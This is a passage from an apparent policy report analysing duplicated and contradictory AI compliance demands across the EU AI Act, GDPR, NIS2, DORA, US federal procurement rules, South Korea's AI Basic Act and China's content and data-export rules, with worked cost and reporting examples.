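CEPS wrote this explanation because another think tank had used its numbers to reach a much larger total. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost to a smaller company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that the larger total seemed to apply the 17% to all AI investment, whereas the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The 17% was also meant for companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The €400,000 probably came from adding €330,000 and €71,400, so it would apply only to a company with no quality management system.

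CEPS is right that the €31 billion is far too high on the study's own assumptions. But according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left the quality management system out of the official estimate because most companies making AI already had one. For a start-up without one, that could be the largest single cost. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked whether the estimate should also include outside lawyers, consultants, staff time and the investments that small companies would abandon.

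Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, limited to products already subject to safety and quality rules. This is closer to the extra cost of a second framework, because those manufacturers have already done some of the work. However, the estimate deserves less weight than the 2021 study because Mills reports it second-hand.

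Actual prices are available for a small part of the work. BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a provider's quality management system under the Act. The number of days depends on factors such as how developed the system is and how many sites the provider has. A five-day assessment would cost €11,950, much less than the estimates for building the system. The screening firm can assess its own products, so it would not have to pay this fee.

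### The cost of a second framework

The extra cost of a second framework has two parts:

extra cost = new work + repeated work

Suppose the screening firm sells four high-risk products and already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the AI Act is its second framework. Suppose also that its existing management system meets 60% of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, but that the firm has done none of the work on individual products. The table uses the 2021 estimates, with a midpoint of €261,500 for the cost of setting up a quality management system.

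| First-year cost of the Act | The firm can reuse its existing work | The firm has to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Four products at €30,000 each | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Quality management system | €104,600 | €261,500 |
| Total | €224,600 | €381,500 |

The difference between the totals, €156,900, is the cost of duplication. The other €224,600 pays for work the firm had not done before, and would be needed even if every authority accepted the firm's existing documents. The firm's spending on ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the first framework and is not in the table.

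The 60% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the existing system covered only 30%, duplication could cost no more than €78,450. The prices are also several years old and come from a study of the proposal rather than the final law. Even so, the calculation shows that the full cost of the AI Act is a poor measure of what fragmentation costs, because a single worldwide AI law with the same requirements would still cost companies a great deal.

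Company size also matters, because a firm needs only one quality management system however many products it sells. If the screening firm started from nothing, its first year would cost €291,500 with one product but about €95,000 per product with four.

### Overlapping impact assessments

Legal studies can show exactly where two laws require similar work. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compared the Act with eight other digital laws and the EU's general system of product rules. They concluded that each law is well targeted on its own, but that the laws together create significant complexity.

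Their main example is impact assessments. The GDPR and the AI Act each require one in some situations, and an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to do a third.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental-rights impact assessment | AI system impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | GDPR | AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Who does it | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Public bodies and some private deployers | Any organisation that follows the standard |
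| Trigger | The use of the data is likely to pose a high risk to people | First use of a high-risk system | The organisation's own process |
| Main question | Is this use of the data necessary and proportionate? | Whom could the system harm, and how will the deployer respond? | How could the system affect individuals, groups and societies? |
| Who receives or checks it | The data-protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority | The auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |

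A public hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency might need all three. Each would describe the same software and patients and many of the same possible errors, so the hospital could write that description once. The rest would differ. For data protection, the hospital would have to consider whether the software needs patients' full medical histories, and for fundamental rights, whether patients who speak little of the local language wait longer than others.

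The two laws also define high risk differently. Under the GDPR, the organisation judges how likely and severe the harm would be in its own case, while under the AI Act the classification depends on whether the system falls into a listed category. An ordinary private employer that uses the screening software would therefore probably need a data protection impact assessment but not a fundamental rights impact assessment.

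Updates could cause more duplication than the first assessment. Graux and colleagues describe a public employer whose supplier makes a major change to its recruitment software. The supplier must revisit its conformity assessment, but it is unclear whether or when the employer must redo its own two assessments. If 50 city councils used the software and each repeated both, one update would lead to 100 reassessments, and the councils might reach different conclusions about the same change.

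Organisations can already avoid some of this work. The Act lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and Fuelle and Sentinella report that many build AI questions into their existing privacy assessments. Graux and colleagues want authorities to recognise one another's assessments, but warn that merging the rules could weaken the distinct protections each law provides.

They found less overlap in some other areas. For example, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess risks, but these assessments rarely duplicate their duties under the AI Act. Where they do, the AI Act lets platforms combine the work.

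Other legal reviews find problems with how the laws fit together. heise online's *AI regulation* reports that a study by the law professor Philipp Hacker found the AI Act insufficiently coordinated with other digital and sector-specific laws. In *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025), the German industry association Bitkom criticizes duplicate provisions and inconsistent definitions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Graux and colleagues rely on Hacker's study at several points and Bitkom's members would benefit from lighter rules. All three also had to predict how the overlaps would work in practice, because deployers do not have to assess fundamental rights under the Act until December 2027.

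### Reporting one incident several times

Incident reports are harder to combine because their deadlines differ so much. Graux and colleagues single out incident reporting as an area where the AI Act overlaps with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Banks and insurers follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | First deadline | Recipient |
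|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider | Normally 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for the most widespread incidents | Market surveillance authority |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours | Data-protection authority |
| NIS2 | A significant incident affecting an important service | The organisation that provides the service | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice | Cybersecurity authority or response team |
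| DORA | A major technology incident | Financial institution | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after discovery | Financial supervisor |

Suppose a bank discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers have copied loan applicants' data and tampered with its credit-scoring system. At noon it classifies the attack as major, so it must notify its financial supervisor by 4 p.m. It must also notify the data-protection authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A week later, the bank finds that the altered system unlawfully rejected older applicants. If the bank built the system itself, it must also report the rejections under the AI Act, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

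All three reports must include an account of what happened, and the bank can reuse much of it. But the supervisor mainly needs to know whether the bank can keep operating, while the data-protection authority needs to know whose data the attackers took. The bank cannot send everyone one complete report on Monday afternoon because it does not yet know about the rejected applicants.

The laws already remove some duplicate reports. DORA's reporting rules generally replace those of NIS2 for banks. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, a provider with equivalent reporting duties under another EU law only has to report breaches of fundamental-rights law under the Act. A similar limit applies to AI in medical devices. But a hospital that loses patient data in a cyberattack may still have to notify both its cybersecurity authority and its data-protection authority within three days.

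### What the EU changed in 2026

The amendments to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 deal with some of this overlap, mostly for companies that make physical products. White & Case describes three relevant changes:

- Machinery is no longer among the products whose AI safety components must directly meet all of the Act's high-risk rules. The EU will set the AI requirements through further rules under machinery law instead.
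- The Commission can limit how the Act applies to other products when the law for their sector has equivalent AI requirements.
- An organisation that wants to assess products under both the Act and a sector's own law can make one application and go through one approval procedure.

The first change should help a company that makes factory robots, because it can eventually deal with AI as part of the machinery rules it already follows. The second only gives the Commission a power, so a lift manufacturer gains nothing until the Commission uses it. The third directly helps the assessment bodies. Manufacturers could benefit if more of these bodies become available, but they still have to prove that their products comply.

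*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), another study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from deeper changes to the rules. The single application is clearly administrative, but the machinery change goes deeper because it changes which law sets the requirements. Workers' protection will depend on how strict the new machinery rules are.

None of the three changes helps the screening firm, because hiring software is not a regulated product and the firm assesses it without an outside body. The same is true of a bank's credit-scoring system. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were glad of the later deadline, but the delay does not remove any duplicated work.

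The overlaps with data protection and cybersecurity also remain. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2 in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI amendments came into force. In the proposal published by the Council of the EU, the Commission also promised practical guidance on applying the AI Act alongside other EU laws. If national authorities follow it, this guidance could reduce duplication sooner than new legislation would.

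### How much existing controls already cover

The cost estimates may overstate the new work some companies face. Sheeran (2026), in *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, argues that regulated industries are ahead of the law on responsible AI. On this view, a company with good controls will find much of the new work familiar, and complaints about duplication mostly come from companies that have not connected their compliance teams.

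British finance offers some evidence for this. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers about what limits their use of AI (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Participants broadly supported the existing rules and saw no immediate need for new ones specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Regulated firms have a reason to oppose extra rules, but they would probably not support the current ones so readily if those rules forced them to repeat a great deal of work.

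An earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), was less favourable. It found that 75% of firms already used AI, but according to Linklaters' *AI in financial services*, the 118 respondents were mainly worried about the high regulatory burden and unclear current regulation. Firms can think the existing rules are the right ones and still find them expensive and unclear.

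Many international organisations also seem to share work between countries. In IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), 60% took one global approach to digital governance and adjusted it where local rules were stricter or looser, 20% used one approach everywhere, and 20% tailored their approach to every market. The report drew on more than 600 responses from IAPP's members, who probably work for better-organised companies than average.

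Data work can be duplicated even where the approach to governance is shared. In a September 2026 discussion reported in White's *Healthcare organizations tackle AI governance in fragmented regulatory environment*, Ranjit Kumble of the drug company Pfizer said that organisations were preparing data separately for each use of AI. Kumble warned that this becomes unsustainable as uses multiply, and suggested that the health sector agree on common privacy safeguards and data standards. Regulation is probably only part of the cause, since a model that reads X-rays and one that selects patients for a drug trial need different data under any law.

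A bank can add AI to procedures that its supervisors have examined for years. A start-up selling its first high-risk product has few controls to build on and no earlier work to repeat. Its costs may be higher than the bank's, but they come from meeting the requirements for the first time, so recognising documents prepared for other frameworks would do little to reduce them.

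## Demands that contradict one another

Duplicated work is expensive, but a company can usually get it done. A contradiction is worse, because obeying one rule means breaking another. Complaints about contradictory AI rules often turn out to describe something milder, so it helps to sort each claim into one of three classes:

- a true contradiction: an act that one rule requires breaches another;
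- a tension: a company can satisfy both rules, but only with extra work;
- a difference in strictness: a company that follows the stricter rule satisfies both.

The deadlines for reporting frontier-model incidents, for example, differ only in strictness. Four other pairs of demands are harder to classify.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it, but the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using some of the data they may need to do so, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. A job-screening firm, for example, cannot easily find out whether its software rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so the firm can compare men with women without this problem.

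EU legislators anticipated the conflict and wrote an exception into the 2024 Act. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses in detail this exception, which originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The EU reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that correcting it is a "substantial public interest", one of the GDPR's grounds for permitting the use of sensitive data.

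The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page sets six conditions. To use real applicants' ethnic origin, the screening firm must:

1. show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
2. limit reuse of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes;
3. restrict access to authorised staff and document it;
4. keep the data from other parties;
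5. delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
6. record why it needed them.

The first condition could rule out a good deal of testing. The firm might give its software pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ, it has found a bias without using any sensitive data. But invented CVs might not reveal that the software marks down graduates of certain schools, most of whom belong to one minority. The firm would then have a good case for using real data.

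Read literally, the fourth condition stops the firm from giving the data to an independent laboratory, even if another framework or a customer calls for an independent test. A contractor that acts only on the firm's instructions might not count as another party, though Article 4a does not make this clear. The firm could also let the laboratory design the test and see only the totals. An employer that already holds the data can now run the test itself, which is probably the most useful effect of the extension.

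These demands are therefore in tension but not contradictory. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the article "does not create any obligation" to test. In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities asked for a strict necessity test, a clear scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text has a strict necessity standard. Providers can already use the exception to prepare for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027. No authority seems to have ruled on it yet, so it is unclear how hard a firm must try to use synthetic data before relying on the exception.

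### Keeping records and deleting personal data

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for "at least six months". The GDPR allows them to keep personal data for "no longer than is necessary", and people can ask a company to erase theirs. A log entry recording that hiring software ranked a particular applicant 212th is personal data, so an employer might seem required both to keep it and to delete it.

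The two laws resolve most of this conflict. The six-month rule applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the right to erasure does not cover data that a company needs to meet a duty under EU or national law. If the applicant asks for deletion after two months, the employer can normally refuse. Once the required period ends, the employer needs another reason to keep the entry, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim.

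However, the employer cannot rely on the AI Act to justify logging everything. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that data-protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. The only exceptions are Article 4a and a provision on supervised test environments. The employer might log a code instead of a name and store the key separately. There seems to be no official guidance yet on how much detail a log should contain.

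Documentation requirements cause less conflict. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that developers that sign the EU's code of practice must keep every version of a model's documentation for ten years after release. But a developer can describe a model's training without naming the people in the data.

The GDPR's right to erasure is harder to apply to trained models than to datasets, because deleting someone's record from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that the right raises concerns about "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget. Retraining a large model from scratch would be very expensive. In December 2024 the EU's data-protection authorities said that regulators must judge case by case whether a model contains personal data. Developers may therefore face a costly duty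 without knowing when it applies. No major AI framework requires a developer to keep one person's data inside a model, so this problem comes from the GDPR alone.

The clearest contradiction arose in May 2025, when an American court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that privacy laws might require it to delete. The GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request to meet a legal duty, but only a duty under EU or member-state law, so a valid request from a European user could have left OpenAI unable to obey both the GDPR and the court. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September.

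A milder conflict could arise from ordinary record-keeping rules, such as the three-year minimum in Colorado's 2026 act. A German employer that recruits in Denver must obey both that act and the GDPR. If a rejected applicant asked for erasure after one year, the employer could not rely on the GDPR's exemption for EU duties, because its duty to keep the records comes from Colorado law. It could probably argue that it still needs the records in case of a legal claim, but it should write down that argument in advance.

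### Neutral models and fair ones

The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as such a dogma. In Europe, providers of high-risk systems must prevent discrimination. A company that sells the same model to an American agency and to European employers could have to meet both sets of requirements.

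Whether the two rulebooks conflict depends on what the company does to its model. Suppose the screening firm uses a language model and finds that it rejects qualified women because of career gaps. Correcting the error makes the rankings more accurate, and the order doesn't forbid it. The order's description of DEI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so both rulebooks condemn some of the same conduct.

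One complaint in the order is that an AI model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. A developer that deliberately trained a language model to rewrite history in this way would have trouble selling it to an agency, but neither the EU nor any American state requires such training.

The demands come closer to conflicting if the firm tries to correct an ethnic imbalance by treating groups differently, such as by setting a lower pass mark for one group. American employment law already bans different cut-off scores by race or sex, regardless of the order. European law allows some positive action but does not generally require it, so the firm can usually choose another method, such as dropping a criterion that disadvantages one group and does not predict performance.

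The order is also narrower than its title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, may suggest. It applies to federal purchases of language models, and a vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order's main rule does not cover a ranking model that does not generate language, though agencies may choose to apply the principles to it.

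#### What agencies ask vendors

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card. They may also ask about "bias evaluations" and any changes made to comply with rules from governments other than the US federal government. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter on the principles in May.

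Asking vendors about European compliance does not forbid it, but Vought also lets agencies use the answers more broadly when comparing bids, if the tender provides for this. A vendor could reasonably worry that an honest answer about the AI Act would hurt its bid, though the order gives no clear reason why it should.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further in the first draft of its contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft named DEI as a dogma, required contractors to disclose changes made for non-federal or commercial compliance frameworks, and said a system must not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The rule on refusals could have conflicted with a frontier developer's safety framework, which California can enforce, if that framework commits the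 developer to blocking requests for help with weapons.

Later versions softened these terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft removed the reference to DEI and limited the government's licence to commercially available features. The draft still required disclosure of changes made to comply with non-federal rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

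The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgements, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. They must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases output bias, a requirement that a European regulator would probably welcome. The government can still check for "unsolicited ideological content", using whatever test it chooses.

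So the texts are in tension at most. A vendor must document why it changed a model and must avoid a few methods of correcting bias. The risk is in enforcement, because an official who regards every fairness adjustment as ideology could suspend a product that complies with the written rules. No agency appears to have done this, and no company seems to have announced a separate model for federal customers because of the neutrality rules.

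Executive Order 14365, the order against state AI laws, makes a more direct claim of contradiction. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. This argument is weak for hiring software, because a ranking of applicants is a recommendation about whom to interview, and changing it does not state anything false.

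### China's rules on content and data

China regulates AI through several sets of rules. Kyrychenko and colleagues list five, including separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. South Korea instead passed a single law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and is much closer to the European model.

| | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
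| Hiring software | High-risk | "High-impact", with duties on risk, explanation and human oversight | Privacy law on automated decisions |
| Political content | No general duty | No general duty in the AI Basic Act | Generative services must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Steps before launch | Conformity assessment and registration for high-risk systems | No general filing | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion |
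| Labels on generated content | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes | Notice to users; labels | Visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Personal data | May leave under safeguards | May leave under safeguards | Critical operators and large data handlers must store data in China |

South Korea's act differs from the EU's mostly in being less strict. It bans no uses of AI outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If the screening firm already meets the EU's high-risk rules, it already does much of what the Korean act requires, though it would still need Korean notices and, above certain size thresholds, a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little enforcement to show how the law works.

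A company can also follow China's rules on filing and labelling without breaking anyone else's. No other country in the table forbids a company to file its algorithm in Beijing. A video can carry both a visible Chinese label and the machine-readable mark that the EU requires, although the Chinese metadata must follow a set format.

Content rules do contradict one another when a company offers a single product worldwide. Suppose it offers the same chatbot in mainland China and to an American agency, and a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The American contract requires reasonable efforts to answer accurately, while the Chinese rules forbid content that the authorities consider harmful to national security or the state's image, so one answer cannot satisfy both.

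A company can avoid conflicts between Chinese and foreign rules by offering one product in China and another elsewhere, because China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Few companies face this conflict, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. Those bound by both sets of rules are mainly multinationals that add AI to products they sell in China, and Chinese developers with users abroad.

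A model can still retain its home country's content controls when it is used abroad. In a 2025 evaluation, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is an agency of a rival government, but the pattern is plausible for models built under Chinese rules. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, others can modify them. The American company Perplexity retrained one DeepSeek model to answer questions censored in China and released the modified version.

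#### Data that a regulator abroad wants to see

A second contradiction, between China's privacy law and the AI Act, has had less attention. The privacy law forbids companies to give personal data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to their training data where the authorities need it for their work.

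A developer in Shanghai might train hiring software on Chinese applicants' CVs and sell it to German employers. If the German authority asked for the dataset, the developer would break Chinese law by sending it without approval and European law by refusing. Extra work by the developer would not resolve this, because only the Chinese authorities can approve the transfer. The developer could avoid the problem by training the European product on data held outside China, which would also make technical sense because Chinese CVs may represent German applicants badly.

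This case is untested because the high-risk duties do not yet apply, but enforcement of older law shows that companies do face this pressure. In May 2025 the Irish data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for failing to ensure that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. European rules restrict data transfers to China and Chinese rules restrict transfers out of it, so a company with users in both places may need two data stores.

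### Separate versions for separate markets

If the rules often contradicted one another, companies would have to withdraw products or build regional versions. There are several documented examples:

- xAI blocked some of Grok's image functions only in places where the images were illegal.
- DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 after the privacy regulator intervened. It returned in April with a revised privacy policy.
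- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.
- Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones in 2024, citing EU competition law, and released them there the following spring.

This evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI products differ by region, or compared them with the many that companies release unchanged. Apple and Meta were also lobbying for lighter rules when they gave their explanations, and a delay may have commercial or technical causes that a company would rather not discuss.

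Most of the examples do not involve contradictory rules. DeepSeek could have used its revised privacy policy everywhere. No country requires xAI to let Grok undress people in photographs, but xAI chose to follow the stricter rule only where it had to. Regional versions therefore show that companies find it cheaper or more profitable to treat markets differently, but not that they had no choice.

### One programme or several

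Companies can no longer make one AI product comply everywhere, but they can still use mostly the same compliance procedures worldwide. A public chatbot, for example, cannot give the same political answers in Beijing and Washington while obeying both sets of rules. But a company can use one inventory, one risk-assessment method and one release-approval process in both places, and let local teams change the settings.

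Most respondents in the IAPP digital governance survey described earlier said their organisations already take roughly this shared approach. The survey covered privacy and other digital rules as well as AI, and did not measure whether the approach satisfied any regulator.

Kyrychenko and colleagues' findings give this view some support. They reviewed more than 40 documents and named four main challenges, none of which involves two countries requiring opposite acts. One challenge is that a single AI decision can breach several laws at once and lead to several penalties. This makes a mistake more serious, but it is also a reason to coordinate compliance centrally, since separate teams might each miss the other laws. However, the researchers were looking for gaps and overlaps, so they may have missed contradictions that a more targeted search would find.

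A company can generally use one core programme with local additions in the EU, South Korea and most American states. In China, it may have to replace parts of the core. For example, a team in Brussels that reads the logs of every system may be unable to read those from Shanghai without meeting China's data-export rules. The company then needs local staff who can investigate an incident on their own, and its head office has to rely on their summary of what went wrong.
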